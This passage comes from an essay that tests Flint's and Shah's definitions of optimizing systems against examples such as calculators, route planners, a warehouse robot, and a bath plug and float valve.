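This objection can be answered because a computer that has finished and stored the right result stays in that state, at least until somebody uses it again. The basin therefore includes the finished states as well as the unfinished states that lead to them, so it contains the target, as Flint requires.

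But the pocket calculator passes in the same way. Whatever its display showed before, it shows 42 after somebody enters 6 × 7 and presses the equals key. It failed in the table because we changed the display *after* the calculation, when nothing was left to correct it. The algebraic program fails that test too. Both pass if we run their calculations repeatedly, because the next run overwrites any wrong answer.

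The convergence test classifies finding a minimum by algebra the same way as multiplying 6 by 7, whether we change the answer during the calculation, change it afterwards or repeat the calculation in a loop. The classification depends on the loop, not on what the program calculates. That seems to me a gap in the definition, and Wentworth's last complaint still holds.

The gap matters less for a system that acts on the world. A warehouse robot might use an algebraic solver to work out the best place for each crate, move the crates there and repeat the calculation every minute. If we move a crate, the robot puts it back. The warehouse as a whole passes Flint's test, even though the solver alone fails it. But Filan's programmer, who has only the code, would have to notice the solver before anyone connected it to a robot.

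### Tools that need a user

The hammer fails the test because we considered it alone on a bench. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a group of people building a house in a sealed chamber, with materials, food, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. If somebody removes a few walls during the night, the builders put up new ones the next day. This system, which includes the builders' hammers, converges on a finished house.

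Flint wouldn't ask how much of the convergence comes from the hammers. But we can still assess them using Shah's earlier suggestion that an object solves a task if adding it turns its surroundings into an optimizing system. The object's performance depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how much disturbance the system can withstand.

Shah meant this to apply to interesting tasks, such as building a chair, and not to tasks such as putting air molecules into one particular arrangement. He then called a computer program an "optimizing AI" if it solves at least one interesting task.

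He immediately saw a problem with this. An accounting program and its user together converge on correct accounts, and a video game and its player converge on winning the game. Both programs count because adding them made the difference, even though the person seems to be doing most of the optimizing. The pocket calculator would count for the same reason if its owner wanted to get a sum right.

Shah suggested that it might help to require the system to withstand changes in any human behavior in its surroundings. This would exclude the accounting program, because the accounts will be wrong if the bookkeeper enters random figures, and the game, because it won't end in a win if the player decides to lose. It would also exclude the hammer.

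But the convergence test also excludes the route planner on a phone, which is clearly an optimizer by the search definition. A driver who ignores the directions can end up anywhere, so under Shah's repair the route planner doesn't count as an optimizer any more than the accounting program does.

We could require the system to withstand only the user's mistakes. This separates route planners from calculators fairly well. A route planner finds a new route when the driver takes a wrong turn, but a calculator displays 48 when someone types 6 × 8 instead of 6 × 7. An accounting program that warns the user when the totals don't match would fall somewhere in between, which seems right.

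### The bath plug

Users aren't the only things that can do most of the work. Here is an original example to test Shah's proposal. A bath holds 150 litres, a tap runs into it at 10 litres a minute, and the drain can carry away 15 litres a minute at any depth. What happens depends on the tap and the plug:

| | Plug out | Plug in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tap off | Empties from any level | Stays at its starting level |
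| Tap on | Empties from any level | Fills from any level |

With the tap on and the plug out, the bath loses 5 litres a minute, so a full bath empties in half an hour. With the plug in, an empty bath fills in 15 minutes, and any more water runs over the side. If somebody scoops 50 litres out of the full bath, it refills in five minutes.

With the tap on, adding the plug therefore turns the bath into an optimizing system for being full, so by Shah's definition the plug solves the task of filling the bath. Yet a plug is a passive constraint like a bottle cap. With the tap off, it just keeps in the water already there, as a cap does.

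A bottle cap can do the plug's job. If we cut the bottom off a plastic bottle and hold it upside down under a slow tap, the water runs straight out of the neck. If we screw the cap on, the bottle fills, stays full, and refills when we tip some water out. The definition classified the cap on an upright bottle correctly only because no water was coming in.

Shah's restriction to interesting tasks doesn't exclude the bath plug, since people often want a full bath. He applied the term "optimizing AI" only to programs, so a rubber plug wouldn't qualify. But we could replace the plug with an electric valve and a program whose only instruction is to keep the valve closed. That program would solve the same task and would be an optimizing AI.

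The repair for accounting programs doesn't clearly help either. Nobody has to do anything while the bath fills, so no user's mistakes could spoil it. If we count turning off the tap as a change in human behavior, the plug fails the test, but so does the machine that refills a bottle, because somebody could disconnect it.

Flint's reply to Shah offers the more useful suggestion that an object should be able to solve its task in a reasonably broad range of surroundings. When the tap runs at up to 15 litres a minute, the bath fills only with the plug in. Above 15, it fills without the plug, and with the tap off, the plug doesn't help. A person with a bucket could fill the bath even with the tap off, by carrying water from the kitchen. The person therefore ranks above the plug, but the suggestion doesn't specify how broad the range must be for an object to count as an optimizer.

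It is also hard to say why the plug deserves the credit. Neither the plug nor the running tap solves the task alone, so whichever we add second seems to solve it. We could average over the two orders and give each half the credit, but half the optimizing still seems too much for a plug.

Flint would attribute the refilling to the whole bath, including its water supply, without dividing it further. I think that is the better answer here, because neither the tap nor the plug does anything differently when the water level drops. After somebody scooped out 50 litres, the tap still ran at 10 litres a minute and the plug stayed where it was. The bath refilled because water that had been running over the side now stayed in.

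A float valve that let in 10 litres a minute when open would also restore the water level in the same bath in five minutes. But the valve would be closed while the bath was full, and would open because the level fell. Flint's definition and Shah's both treat the two baths alike, although only the valve responds to the water level.
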